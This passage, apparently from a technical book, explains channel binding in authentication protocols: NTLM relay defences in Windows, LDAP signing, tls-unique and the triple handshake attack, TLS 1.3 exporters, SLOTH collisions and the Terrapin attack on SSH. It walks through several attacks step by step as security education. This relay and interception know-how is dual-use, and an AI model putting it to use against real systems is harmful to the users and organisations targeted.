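Getting the victim to log in can be easy, because Windows may try to log in automatically when it follows a link to a file on another machine. Microsoft's *Mitigating NTLM Relay Attacks by Default* (2024) lists Office documents and emails as effective places to hide such links. Attackers have relayed logins to Microsoft's Exchange mail server, the service that issues a company's internal certificates, and the company's directory, which is a particularly valuable target because it holds the accounts and permissions for the whole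 network. Microsoft fixes ways to trigger a login as they are discovered, but new ones keep appearing, so it also tries to make the target servers reject relayed logins.

Microsoft calls this defence Extended Protection for Authentication. When a client logs in over TLS, it includes a channel-binding token, which the server checks against its own end of the channel. An attacker cannot replace the token without a key derived from the user's password. The token is often a hash of the server's certificate, which identifies the server but not the individual connection.

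### Why directories need both signing and channel binding

Clients query a Windows directory with the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). A directory server has two settings that protect against relays, one that requires signing and one that requires channel binding. LDAP signing adds a checksum to each message after the login. Without TLS, the key for these checksums comes from the login, and only someone who knows the password can derive it. An attacker can relay the login but can't sign the commands that follow, so the server rejects those commands.

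If the attacker connects to the directory over TLS, however, the server treats the signing requirement as met because TLS already protects the messages. The attacker has the keys for that protection, since they come from the TLS handshake. PEAP had the same flaw when it protected the Wi-Fi connection with the tunnel's keys. Channel binding prevents this attack because the victim's response does not contain the right token for the attacker's TLS channel.

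Microsoft's *LDAP session security settings and requirements after ADV190023 is installed* distinguishes five kinds of session:

| LDAP session | Effect of requiring signing | Effect of requiring channel binding |
|---|---|---|
| Password sent without TLS | Server rejects the session | None |
| NTLM or Kerberos login without TLS | Client must sign or encrypt with keys from the login | None |
| Password sent over TLS | TLS meets the requirement | None |
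| Client certificate over TLS | TLS meets the requirement | None |
| NTLM or Kerberos login over TLS | TLS meets the requirement | Client must send a valid token |

Kerberos is the newer login protocol that Microsoft recommends in place of NTLM. Neither setting protects a password sent over TLS, because the client sends the password itself to whoever is at the other end. The password's safety depends on the client checking the server's certificate. A login with a client certificate doesn't need a token to stop a relay, because the client proves its identity within the TLS handshake.

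### Defaults in Windows Server and Exchange

Channel binding for LDAP became available in 2017, but administrators had to switch it on. In March 2020 Microsoft added a policy setting and log entries to help them, but left the defaults unchanged. It later added audit records that identify clients which would fail under a stricter setting. Windows Server 2025, released in late 2024, was the first version to have channel binding on by default.

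Even there, the default is "When Supported". Clients that advertise support for channel binding must send a correct token, and the server lets other clients log in without one. This protects an up-to-date Windows computer even if the attacker contacts it outside TLS, because the server requires a token and does not receive one, but it does not protect users whose software lacks support. Microsoft's *Domain controller* recommends the stricter setting, "Always", but warns that clients without support will then be unable to query the directory over TLS. *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing Requirements* (AlanLaPietra, 2019), a Microsoft employee's guide last updated in November 2025, describes support as rare outside Windows.

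LDAP signing is easier to enforce because more systems support it. New directories on Windows Server 2025 require it unless an administrator turns the requirement off. But directories upgraded from an older version keep their previous settings, and on Windows Server 2019 and earlier, signing was optional and channel binding was off by default.

Microsoft has also turned on Extended Protection by default for two other frequent targets. Exchange Server 2019 has had it on by default since an update in February 2024, but Microsoft first had to adapt Exchange to work with it in several configurations. Administrators of Exchange Server 2016 have to run a script to turn it on. The other target is the certificate service in Windows Server 2025, where the default is again "When Supported".

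File servers can still be vulnerable to relayed logins. In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) published a relay vulnerability, CVE-2025-55234, in the Windows implementation of Server Message Block (SMB), the file-sharing protocol. A server is safe if it is set to require signing, use Extended Protection or accept only encrypted connections. For SMB, Extended Protection checks the name of the service that the client meant to reach. If a victim logs in to the attacker's machine and the attacker relays the login to a file server, the login contains the wrong name and the file server can reject it.

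The September update did not turn on either defence, because some older systems and products from other companies support neither. It gave administrators a way to log which clients would stop working, but this logging is also off by default. The logs can be wrong, because some clients support signing without advertising it and others advertise it but sign incorrectly.

Microsoft plans to eventually stop using NTLM. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Moves Closer to Disabling NTLM*, the next major releases of Windows and Windows Server will disable it by default. Organisations with older software may need to turn it back on, and their servers will still need signing and channel binding.

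## tls-unique and the attack that made two channels look the same

Windows usually binds a login to the server's certificate, which is the same on every connection to that server. Binding a login to one particular TLS connection requires a value that no other connection shares. From 2010 the standard choice was tls-unique, which comes from the end of the TLS handshake. In 2014, researchers showed how an intermediary can give two connections the same tls-unique value, so that a relayed login passes the check.

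### A recipe for binding a login to a channel

The general standard by Williams distinguishes unique bindings, which identify exactly one channel, from end-point bindings, which identify only a party at one end. The standard's main goal was efficiency. An application could leave encryption to a lower network layer, where dedicated hardware can do it. A file server with many users on one connection could encrypt that connection once instead of keeping separate keys for each user. This is safe only if each user's login confirms that nobody sits in the middle of the encrypted connection.

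The login method normally carries the binding value. If it has no field for the value but can protect messages, the two sides exchange the value in a protected message. The value begins with the name of its type to make clear what it identifies. If one channel runs inside another of the same type, both sides use the innermost channel. The application must not send anything confidential until the check has succeeded. The value doesn't have to be secret, but it must not reveal anything about the channel's keys.

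The session ID, a label the server assigns during the handshake, was an obvious candidate for channel binding in TLS. Williams rejected it because an intermediary posing as the server can give the client the same ID it received from the real server. Williams considered the finished messages sufficient, since both sides compute them from a secret key and everything in the handshake.

### The first finished message

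tls-unique belongs to TLS 1.2 and earlier versions, whose handshake differs a little from the TLS 1.3 handshake. The client and server first agree on a pre-master secret. From this they derive a master secret, which is the source of all the connection's keys, and then they exchange finished messages.

A client that has connected before can resume its session. The client and server then skip the certificates and the slow public-key operations, and derive fresh keys from the old master secret and two new nonces. Most connections between browsers and large websites were resumptions.

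*Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) defines tls-unique as the first Finished message in the connection's most recent handshake. The client sends that message in a full handshake, and the server sends it in a resumed one. The original definition was the client's Finished message from the connection's first handshake, but Altman and colleagues changed it to match what the first deployments had implemented.

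Under the new definition, the value can change during a connection because TLS 1.2 lets the two sides renegotiate by running another handshake inside the existing channel. If they renegotiate during a login, they may compare different values, causing the login to fail needlessly. Servers must therefore not request renegotiation while a user is logging in. Renegotiation had also been vulnerable to a splicing attack, published in 2009, and tls-unique relied on the fix, which ties each handshake to the one before it.

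Altman and colleagues also considered an intermediary with one TLS channel on each side. They wrote that the finished messages on the two channels would differ, "given that the attacker cannot force them to be the same". They gave no argument for this, and it turned out to be wrong.

### How SCRAM puts the value into a password proof

*Salted Challenge Response Authentication Mechanism (SCRAM) SASL and GSS-API Mechanisms* (Newman, Menon-Sen and colleagues, 2010) made tls-unique the default binding for SCRAM, a new password login. Most applications at the time sent the password through TLS, whereas a SCRAM client proves that it knows the password without sending it.

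The client and server exchange four messages, made up of short labelled fields:

| Message | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Client's first | p=tls-unique | A flag that channel binding is required, and its type |
| | n | The username |
| | r | The client's nonce |
| Server's first | r | The client's nonce followed by the server's |
| | s | The salt, a random string stored with the account |
| | i | The iteration count, normally at least 4,096 |
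| Client's final | c | The opening flag again, followed by the tls-unique value from the client's end |
| | r | Both nonces again |
| | p | The client's proof |
| Server's final | v | The server's proof |

To compute its proof, the client first runs the password and the salt through a MAC i times, which slows down anyone who tries to guess passwords. The result is the salted password. The client then computes:

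ClientKey = MAC(salted password, "Client Key")

StoredKey = hash(ClientKey)

Signature = MAC(StoredKey, AuthMessage)

Proof = ClientKey XOR Signature

AuthMessage joins the first three messages, leaving out the proof and the opening flag, but the c field repeats the flag. XOR combines two strings bit by bit, and repeating it with the same string restores the original.

The server keeps StoredKey but not ClientKey, so a thief who copies its database can't log in with that alone. To check the proof, the server computes the same signature, XORs it with the proof to recover ClientKey, and tests whether the hash of ClientKey equals StoredKey. It also builds its own version of the c field from its end of the TLS connection and compares it with the one the client sent.

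Suppose an intermediary relays the exchange between two TLS channels with different tls-unique values, L on the client's side and R on the server's. The client's c field contains L, but the server expects R. If the intermediary replaces L with R, AuthMessage changes and the client's proof no longer matches it. The intermediary can't compute a new proof without the password.

An attacker might instead try to stop the client from using channel binding. A server that supports binding advertises a version of SCRAM whose name ends in "-PLUS", and an intermediary could delete that name from the server's list of mechanisms. A client that supports binding but doesn't see a PLUS version must open with the flag "y" instead of "p". A server that supports binding must reject any login with a "y", because the flag shows that somebody has tampered with the list. The intermediary can't change the flag either,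 because the client repeats it in the c field, which the proof covers. Clients that don't support binding send "n" and log in without it, unless the server requires the PLUS version.

SCRAM doesn't prevent an attacker from getting the two sides to use a weaker type of binding. Binding also doesn't protect a weak password. The intermediary's login fails, but it has seen enough of the exchange to test password guesses offline.

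### Two connections with one master secret

The 2014 attack is known as the triple handshake attack. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used it in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* to defeat several standard ways of authenticating over TLS. Only the first two handshakes matter for tls-unique. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015) describes them step by step and standardises a repair.

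The attack begins with how TLS 1.2 computes the master secret:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client's nonce, server's nonce)

This computation does not include the server's certificate. The client connects to the attacker's server, and the attacker connects to the honest server. In the simplest case, both connections use RSA key exchange, in which the client picks the pre-master secret and encrypts it with the public key from the server's certificate.

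1. The attacker forwards the client's hello to the honest server and the server's hello back to the client. Both connections now have the same nonces, cipher and session ID.
2. The honest server sends its certificate. The attacker replaces it with its own.
3. The client encrypts a pre-master secret for the attacker. The attacker decrypts it, encrypts it again for the honest server and sends it on.
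4. The attacker computes separate finished messages for each connection, and both handshakes succeed.

Both connections now have the same master secret and traffic keys. This is an unknown key-share attack in which the attacker also knows the key. It already defeats the cryptographic binding in PEAP and similar Wi-Fi logins, because they take the tunnel's secret from these values.

tls-unique still works at this stage. The two transcripts contain different certificates, so the finished messages differ and the honest server would reject a relayed SCRAM login. The attacker therefore waits until the client reconnects and resumes its session. It resumes its own session with the honest server at the same time and forwards every message unchanged. A resumed handshake mentions neither party's identity and proves only that each side knows the master secret, which is the same on both connections.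 Both handshakes succeed with identical transcripts.

| | After the full handshakes | After both resumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonces | Same | Same |
| Master secret | Same | Same |
| Server certificate | Different | Not sent |
| Transcript | Different | Same |
| tls-unique | Different | Same |

The client now logs in to the attacker's server with SCRAM. The attacker forwards the honest server's nonce, salt and iteration count, and the client returns a proof over L. Since L and R are equal, the honest server accepts the proof. The attacker still knows the connection's keys and can then send commands in the client's name.

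The attack works only if the client is willing to connect to the attacker's server and uses the same password there as at the honest one. Both sides must also allow resumption. On the web, an attacker can easily cause the connection, because any page can make a browser load something from another site. Preferring a better key exchange than RSA was not a complete defence, because the client and server would often still accept RSA if the attacker offered nothing else.

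### Why both sides must contribute

In the RSA version, the client alone chooses the pre-master secret. The attacker is the client on the right connection, so it can reuse the secret chosen by the client on the left. The server alone chooses the session ID, so the attacker, acting as the server on the left connection, can reuse the ID chosen by the server on the right. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Pironti (2015) concluded that a binding value for compound authentication must be contributive, meaning that neither party can determine it alone.

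This requirement isn't enough by itself. The two nonces together are contributive, but the attacker makes them match by forwarding them. The value must also cover something that the attacker has to change to stay in the middle, such as the certificate or the Diffie–Hellman values.

A Diffie–Hellman key is computed from both parties' secrets, but it isn't always contributive, because some public values limit the key to a few possibilities whatever the other party's secret is. In the earlier example with modulus 23, if an attacker sends 22 as its public value, the other party computes 22^y, which is 1 if their secret y is even and 22 if it is odd. If the attacker sends 22 to two people, they have an even chance of getting the same key. With Alice's secret 6 and Bob's secret 15, the attempt fails because she gets 1 and he gets 22, but the attacker can try again on new connections. In general,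 a value that can produce only k different keys gives the attacker a 1 in k chance of a match.

Many designers thought such values harmless as long as each secret was used only once. An attacker who takes part in an exchange learns its key anyway, so making the key predictable gains the attacker nothing by itself. But it does help the attacker if a later login relies on two connections having different keys. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Pironti found several protocols with this weakness.

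IKEv2, the second version of IPsec's key exchange, requires machines to reject the public values 0, 1 and −1 (22 in the example). It did not require machines that never reuse a secret to reject other values that give few possible results. Some of its standard groups contain many such values, and several open-source implementations skipped the full check. An intermediary could forward the nonces, send both victims the same bad value and get matching keys with probability 1 in k. This defeated a proposed channel binding for IKEv2 that was derived from the key and nonces. The intermediary could then resume both connections and make their transcripts match too, as in TLS. The practical impact was small because few products used the IKEv2 features that the attack needs.

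Curve25519 is a popular elliptic curve for Diffie–Hellman exchanges. Its design accepts every 32-byte string as a public key, although 12 of these strings represent points for which the exchange has at most eight possible results. If neither victim checks for them, the intermediary gets the same key on both connections with probability at least 1 in 8. The slides for *Verified Contributive Channel Bindings for Compound Authentication* (Delignat-Lavaud, Bhargavan and Pironti, 2015) quote the curve's designer, Daniel Bernstein, as calling the exclusion of these points "unnecessary for Diffie-Hellman". That reasoning may hold for keeping a key secret, but it is not enough for a binding value derived from the key.

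With Secure Remote Password (SRP), a key exchange based on a password, the attack doesn't depend on luck. Both sides compute the key

g^(b(a + hx))

where a is the client's secret, b is the server's secret, x comes from the password and h is a number that both sides can compute. The attacker first registers an account at the honest server with x = 0. When the victim connects to the attacker's server, the attacker picks b = 0. On its own connection to the honest server it picks a = 0. Both exponents are then zero, so both keys are 1. The SRP standard required software to reject only the public value 0, and the widely used OpenSSL library checked nothing more.

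### What compound authentication should guarantee

These attacks don't contradict the usual security definition for a key exchange, because that definition covers one run of one protocol. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Pironti called it agreement. It means that if party a completes a run, the attacker does not hold the other side's credential, and the run's secrets have not leaked, then some party b has a matching run in the opposite role, with the same public parameters and the same session key. The parameters include both sides' credentials, the session ID and the channel-binding value.

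Compound authentication extends this to a sequence of runs l₁, …, lₙ, such as a TLS handshake, a resumption and a SCRAM login. Suppose party a completes the whole sequence, and in at least one run lᵢ the other side's credential is safe and the secrets have not leaked. Then a single party b has a matching run for every run in the sequence, and agrees with a on the parameters and key of each.

The definition is demanding because one sound run must be enough to authenticate all the others. For example, an attacker who has stolen a server's TLS key but does not know a user's password must still be unable to impersonate that user to the server. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues justify assuming that the outer protection can fail by citing cases in which it did, including the Heartbleed bug, which exposed private keys, and applications that never check the server's name. The fix for TLS renegotiation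 has a weaker goal, guaranteeing agreement on earlier handshakes only if the credential in the last one is safe.

In a channel synchronisation attack, two parties finish with the same channel-binding value, and each has used an honest credential somewhere in the sequence, but they disagree about some parameter. An attacker can usually turn this disagreement into impersonation through one further login that relies on the binding value.

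### Searching for the attacks by machine

Researchers had found most of the earlier attacks by hand. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Pironti instead modelled about 20 protocol variants in ProVerif. Each model allows any number of sessions, run by honest parties or by an attacker who controls the network. A client or server can start a new connection, or pick an old session from a table and resume, re-key or renegotiate it. The attacker also gets each session's keys once the session completes. In the SCRAM model, the user may have the same password at the attacker's server and the honest one.

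To find synchronisation attacks, they added a process that searches the tables of finished sessions for a client and a server with the same binding value but different keys or credentials. ProVerif either proves that no such pair can exist or finds a way to produce one. Compound authentication was harder to express because a sequence can have any length. To handle this, they gave each session a log containing its new parameters and the previous log. The protocol never transmits the log, so the test is whether agreement on the binding value guarantees agreement on the log.

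In the model, bad Diffie–Hellman values stay the same whatever the exponent. This exaggerates the attacker's power, since a 1 in 8 chance becomes a certainty, but it means the proofs don't depend on the attacker being unlucky.

ProVerif proved that the TLS client gets agreement on each individual handshake, whether new, resumed or renegotiated, and that the server gets agreement on each SCRAM login. When TLS, resumption and SCRAM were combined, it found the attack with matching tls-unique values. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, this was the first time an automated tool had reconstructed the triple handshake attacks.

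### Repeated key exchanges in SSH

SSH did better because its session keys depend on a hash of the key exchange, which covers the server's public key, both Diffie–Hellman values and the shared secret. ProVerif found no way to give two connections the same keys, even with bad Diffie–Hellman values.

The SSH specification recommends replacing keys every hour or every gigabyte of data by running another key exchange on the same connection. The hash of the first exchange becomes the connection's permanent session ID, which is used to derive the keys in every later exchange. This defeats a splicing attack in which the attacker opens its own connection to a server and passes off an honest client's first key exchange as a later exchange on that connection. The client and server agree on the shared secret but have different session IDs, so they derive different keys and can't decrypt each other's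 next message.

Williams had suggested the session ID as SSH's channel-binding value. It ties each exchange to the first one, but does not tie the later exchanges to each other. If an attacker learns the keys of the first exchange, it can exploit this as follows:

1. The client and server complete the first exchange, and the user logs in. The attacker obtains the session's keys, for example through a bug on either machine.
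2. The client starts a second exchange. The attacker intercepts it and answers with its own server key, which SSH permits, and runs a separate exchange with the real server.
3. The client starts a third exchange, and the attacker lets it run between the client and the real server.

The client and server finish with the same keys and the same session ID, but in the second exchange each was talking to the attacker. Nothing in the third exchange reveals this. The attack is less serious than the one on TLS because it needs a leaked session key, and someone who has that key can already tamper with the connection. The user's login remains secure because SSH allows login only after the first exchange, and a ProVerif proof shows that the login and that exchange belong to the same pair of parties.

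The proposed repair is to include the previous exchange's hash in each new one:

Hᵢ = hash(messages, server's public key, both Diffie–Hellman values, shared secret, Hᵢ₋₁)

with H₀ empty. The latest hash then covers the whole history, and a separate session ID is no longer necessary.

### Hashing the handshake into the master secret

The repair for TLS leaves the definition of tls-unique alone and changes the master secret. Both sides hash all the handshake messages from the client's hello to the message that carries the client's half of the key exchange. They use this session hash in place of the two nonces:

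master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

In the attack, the client's transcript contains the attacker's certificate and the server's transcript contains the server's own. The session hashes therefore differ, and so do the master secrets, even though the attacker has forwarded the nonces and the pre-master secret. When the attacker later tries to forward a resumed handshake, the finished messages from one side fail the other side's check. To complete both handshakes, the attacker has to compute separate finished messages, so the tls-unique values differ again. A similar proposal for IKEv2 adds the two public Diffie–Hellman values to the computation of the session key.

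The TLS fix works only if both sides support it, which they negotiate through an extension in their hello messages. If a session began with the new master secret and either side omits the extension when resuming it, the other side must abort the handshake. Clients and servers may still connect to peers that don't support the extension, but Bhargavan and colleagues then forbid them to use tls-unique on a resumed connection or to derive keys for a login from the master secret.

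The session hash doesn't cover the whole handshake, because both sides need the master secret before they can compute the finished messages. The parts it leaves out include the session ticket, a record that some servers give the client to present when it resumes the session. An attacker might be able to make a client store a ticket from a different session. Nobody knew of an attack based on this in 2015, but applications that keep extra information in tickets need to examine the risk.

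The ProVerif results compare the protocols with and without their repairs:

| Protocol | Values an attacker can make match | Compound authentication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH with login and repeated exchanges | None | Fails between exchanges, holds for the login | 1.9 s |
| The same with the cumulative hash | None | Holds | 0.6 s |
| TLS with resumption and SCRAM | Session ID, master secret, nonces | Fails | 15.6 s |
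| The same with the session hash | None | Holds | 21.6 s |

The last result is a proof that, in the model, tls-unique with the repaired master secret stops relayed SCRAM logins. TLS 1.3 changed the key computation again, and applications running over it use an exporter value instead of tls-unique.

ProVerif's proofs are symbolic, which means they treat encryption, signatures and hashes as perfect. An attacker in the model can't guess even a short password, so the proofs don't cover the offline guessing that SCRAM permits. They also don't cover attacks that exploit how TLS pads encrypted data, or implementation bugs. The models simplify Diffie–Hellman arithmetic and cover only some of the ways an honest party's credentials could leak partway through.

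The assumption of perfect hashing matters most for the repair, because the session hash separates two connections only if the attacker can't find two different handshakes with the same hash. TLS 1.2 normally uses SHA-256 or a stronger function for this hash. Older versions join the outputs of MD5 and SHA-1, and researchers have found collisions for both functions.

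## Transcript hashes and exporters in TLS 1.3, and what SSH's transcript left out

The triple handshake attack succeeded because TLS 1.2 computed its master secret from too little of the handshake. In TLS 1.3, nearly every key and signature depends on a hash of the handshake so far, and applications can derive a binding value from the same keys. SSH hashes only selected parts of its handshake, and in 2023 researchers showed that an attacker could exploit the omissions to delete encrypted messages without either side noticing.

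### The server's signature and the finished messages

The transcript hash in TLS 1.3 covers every handshake message up to the point where a party computes it, so later values cover more than earlier ones. In the current specification, which Rescorla edited for the IETF, the server signs four items joined together:

1. 64 spaces
2. the text "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify"
3. a zero byte
4. the transcript hash, from the client's hello to the server's certificate

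The spaces fix a weakness in earlier versions, where the signed data began with the client's 32-byte nonce. A malicious client could therefore get the server's signature on a message whose first 32 bytes it had chosen. The spaces fill the positions that the two nonces used to occupy.

The fixed text separates different uses of the same key. A client signs text containing "client" instead of "server", so an attacker cannot pass off one side's signature as the other's. A message signed in an unrelated protocol is also unlikely to begin with this text.

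The server's finished message is a MAC over the transcript up to and including that signature:

finished = MAC(finished key, hash(client's hello, …, server's signature))

As in SIGMA, the signature shows who the server is and the MAC shows that it knows the key. The client's Finished message covers all of this, along with the server's Finished message and, if the client has a certificate, that certificate and the client's signature.

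### The transcript in the keys

TLS 1.3 derives its keys from up to two secrets. One is a pre-shared key, which an operator installed or which comes from an earlier connection. The other is the shared secret from the Diffie–Hellman exchange, or from a newer kind of key exchange. The parties mix them in three stages:

early secret = Extract(0, pre-shared key)

handshake secret = Extract(Derive(early secret, "derived", ""), shared secret)

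main secret = Extract(Derive(handshake secret, "derived", ""), 0)

Extract mixes a new secret into the current one. Derive(secret, label, messages) computes a new value from the secret, the label and the transcript hash of the messages. If there is no pre-shared key, TLS 1.3 uses zeros in its place.

These three secrets depend on no messages directly. The transcript enters when the parties derive working keys from them. Each value below covers the handshake from the client's hello to the message in the second column:

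| Value | Last message covered |
|---|---|
| Keys for early data, early exporter secret | Client's hello |
| Keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake | Server's hello |
| Server's signature | Server's certificate |
| Server's finished message | Server's signature |
| Keys for application data, exporter secret | Server's finished message |
| Client's signature, if any | Client's certificate |
| Client's finished message | Client's signature, if any |
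| Resumption secret | Client's finished message |

TLS 1.3 removes what an intermediary needs to make two connections look the same. It has no RSA key exchange, so the client can no longer choose the shared secret alone. Both sides must also end the handshake if a Curve25519 exchange produces all zeros, which an attacker could force with a bad public value. Even if an attacker did obtain the same shared secret on two connections, their different server certificates would lead to different keys for application data.

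The protection extends to resumed sessions. The resumption secret covers the whole first handshake, including any certificates, and is used to derive the pre-shared key for the next connection. A client that resumes a session adds a binder to its hello, which is a MAC computed with a key derived from that pre-shared key. In the triple handshake attack, the intermediary forwarded the resumed handshake unchanged. In TLS 1.3 the honest server would reject the forwarded binder, because its session with the intermediary produced a different pre-shared key. The intermediary could compute a new binder, but then the two hellos would differ, and so would everything that depends on them.

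### Exporters and tls-exporter

An exporter gives an application a value of its own without exposing the connection's keys:

TLS-Exporter(label, context, length) = Expand(Derive(exporter secret, label, ""), "exporter", hash(context), length)

Derive calls Expand internally, and Expand's last input sets the length of the output. The label names the purpose, so two applications on the same connection get unrelated values. The context is any further data that the value should depend on.

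TLS 1.3 came out in 2018 without a channel binding, because its designers had not analysed whether one would be safe. Whited (2022), in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*, filled the gap with tls-exporter, which calls the exporter with these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Label | EXPORTER-Channel-Binding |
| Context | Empty |
| Length | 32 bytes |

The result replaces tls-unique as the default binding for SCRAM over TLS 1.3. Applications must not use it as a key.

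tls-exporter also works over TLS 1.2 if both sides use the repaired master secret and renegotiation is off. IANA's *Channel-Binding Types*, the official registry, was updated in July 2026 and lists tls-exporter under the current TLS 1.3 specification and tls-unique under TLS 1.2.

tls-exporter is easy to adopt because many TLS libraries already had an exporter function. When Neustradamus asked Mozilla to support it (*RFC 9266*), someone replied that Mozilla's library could already produce the value and that there were probably no plans to support tls-unique. But the value protects users only once a mail or chat program includes it in its login. Neustradamus later also asked for SCRAM with channel binding, citing an interception of the chat service jabber.ru.

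### What the exporter leaves out

The exporter secret does not cover the client's certificate. Both sides derive the secret at the same point in the transcript as the application data keys, right after the server's Finished message. This lets the server start sending data without waiting for the client's reply, which contains the certificate.

The exported value is therefore the same whichever certificate the client presents, if any. Two parties who compare values can confirm that they share a connection, but not that they agree on who the client is. If a server uses the value before the client's finished message arrives, the client's hello could still be a replay. An application that relies on client certificates has to wait for the finished message and check the certificate separately.

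The early exporter is weaker still. A client with a pre-shared key can send data with its hello, before the server has answered. An exporter for this data can cover only the hello, and its secret comes from the pre-shared key alone. The server adds nothing fresh, so the value isn't contributive. An attacker who records the hello and replays it, perhaps to another machine in the same company, can make the receiving machine compute the same value. The specification requires the ordinary exporter unless an application explicitly chooses the early one. It also recommends separate programming interfaces for the two, to prevent accidental use of the wrong one.

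tls-exporter has another limit, which Whited discusses at length. The value identifies a connection but not a particular login on it. If two logins run over one connection, both use the same 32 bytes, and an attacker might move a message from one login to the other. A different context for each login would separate them, but tls-exporter always leaves the context empty. Whited therefore forbids applications to use the value for more than one login per connection, and requires them to close the connection when the protocol that used it ends. Most applications run only one login on each connection anyway.

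### Proving identity after the handshake

A server sometimes learns only after the handshake that it needs to know who the client is, for example when a visitor to a public website opens a restricted page. TLS 1.3 lets the server request a certificate then, if the client offered this option in its ClientHello. The client's signature covers the complete handshake, the server's request and the client's certificate. The request should contain an unpredictable value, because otherwise someone with brief access to the client's private key could prepare signatures in advance and use them after losing access.

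Exported authenticators, which the IETF standardised in 2022, move this exchange out of TLS and into the application's own messages. Either side can use them, so a server can also prove that it holds a second certificate. The sender supplies a certificate, a signature and a finished message, much as in the handshake. However, the signature covers a value from the exporter instead of the original handshake messages, and the key for the finished message also comes from the exporter. The recipient computes the same values from its own end of the connection. If an intermediary relays an authenticator to a different connection, the exported values differ and the check fails. Some designs for remote attestation build on this mechanism.

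### Transcript collisions

All these values depend on the hash. If an attacker can find two different transcripts with the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. An intermediary is well placed to try this because it takes part in both handshakes and chooses some of the messages in each. It can vary meaningless data in optional fields until the two hashes match.

Finding two messages with the same hash is much easier than finding a message with one particular hash. For an n-bit hash, matching a given value takes about 2^n attempts. But if the attacker can vary both messages, 2^(n/2) candidates for each make 2^n pairs, one of which should match. Cryptographers call this the birthday bound. Finding a match takes less work than the bound suggests for functions with known weaknesses, such as MD5 and SHA-1.

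In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent published a family of such attacks on TLS, IPsec's key exchange and SSH, under the name SLOTH. One target was tls-unique. Before TLS 1.3, a finished message was always 12 bytes (96 bits) long, however strong the hash behind it. By the birthday bound, an attacker needs about 2^48 attempts to make two such values match. A machine testing a billion candidates a second would take a little over three days. The repaired master secret does not help, because the weakness is the length of the value.

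In TLS 1.3, a Finished message is as long as the hash function's output, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. The tls-exporter value is also 32 bytes. A birthday attack on a 32-byte value would take about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. The specification also forbids SHA-1 in handshake signatures and requires a party to end the handshake if it would need MD5 to check a certificate.

### What SSH hashes

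A transcript protects only what it includes, however strong the hash. An SSH connection begins with the two sides announcing their software versions and exchanging lists of the algorithms they support. They then run a key exchange, in which the server signs an exchange hash:

H = hash(V_C, V_S, I_C, I_S, K_S, X, K)

V_C and V_S are the client's and server's version announcements, and I_C and I_S are their algorithm lists, which also contain nonces. K_S is the server's public key, X holds the public values of the key exchange, and K is the shared secret. Both sides also use H to derive their keys. Each side then sends a "new keys" message and starts encrypting.

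The exchange hash covers everything that affects the choice of algorithms or the shared secret. It leaves out other messages that SSH permits and that seem to have no effect. An "ignore" message, for example, carries meaningless data to confuse anyone studying traffic patterns, and software had to accept it at any time, including during the handshake.

The messages left out of SSH's transcript still have one effect, because each side counts the messages it sends and receives. Neither side sends its count over the network. Once encryption begins, the sender includes its count in the MAC of each message, and the receiver checks the MAC using its own count. If an attacker deletes, repeats or reorders messages, the counts differ and the check fails. SSH did not restart the count when encryption began, so the count still included the unprotected handshake messages.

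### The Terrapin attack

Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, combined these two facts. An attacker who controls the network between a client and a server inserts one "ignore" message during the handshake, which puts the client's count one ahead. Once encryption begins, the attacker deletes the server's first encrypted message, and the counts agree again. Miller (2025), in *SSH Strict KEX extension*, gives this example:

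| Message to the client | Server's count | Client's count normally | Client's count in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ignore", from the attacker | – | – | 1 |
| Key exchange reply | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New keys | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Extension list (encrypted) | 3 | 3 | Deleted |
| Login service accepted (encrypted) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The attacker never learns a key or forges a MAC. The server's signature is valid because the exchange hash does not cover the inserted message, and the next encrypted message passes its check because the client's sequence counter is at 4. By inserting more messages, the attacker can delete more from the start of the encrypted stream, in either direction.

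The extension list is usually the only message worth deleting for an attacker, because the connection stalls without the others. The server uses this list to tell the client which newer features it supports. Without it, the client may choose a weaker signature algorithm for its login. The client also does not turn on a defence, introduced in OpenSSH 9.5, against attackers who guess what someone is typing from the timing of the keystrokes. Miller, who works on OpenSSH, considers the practical impact limited.

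Whether the attack works depends on the cipher. It always succeeds against ChaCha20-Poly1305 if the attacker knows the length of the deleted message, because in SSH this cipher carries nothing from one message to the next except the count. AES-GCM is safe because it keeps its own counter, which starts from a value derived from the keys. With one older type of cipher, the deletion garbles the start of the next message but the MAC still passes, so the outcome depends on how the software handles the garbled message. In 10,000 trials on such a cipher, success rates ranged from 0.03% to 84%, depending on the software and the attacker's method. In October 2023, 71.6% of the 15.2 million SSH servers that Bäumer and colleagues found on the internet supported at least one vulnerable cipher, and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

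The consequences were worse for AsyncSSH, a Python library. Its server accepted a login request during the handshake and saved it until the login stage. An attacker with an account on the same server could insert a request with their own name and password into a victim's connection. The victim was then logged in to the attacker's account, where the attacker could read every keystroke or display a false password prompt. This reverses an ordinary relay attack, in which the attacker moves a victim's login into the attacker's own channel.

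Earlier work had proved SSH's encrypted channel secure with ChaCha20-Poly1305. Bäumer and colleagues found that the proof assumed both counts were zero when encryption began, which is not true in SSH. The assumption was hard to spot because the published version of the earlier paper left out the detailed algorithms.

TLS nearly had a similar problem. In 2015 Cédric Fournet warned that a draft of TLS 1.3 no longer reset its sequence numbers when the keys changed, and the designers restored the reset. The final version leaves some messages out of the transcript, including alerts and a leftover message type that receivers must silently drop during the handshake. An attacker can insert one of these, but the reset removes any effect on the sequence numbers when the keys change. IPsec's key exchange signs only part of its handshake, but it also resets the sequence numbers and so resists the attack.

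### Strict key exchange

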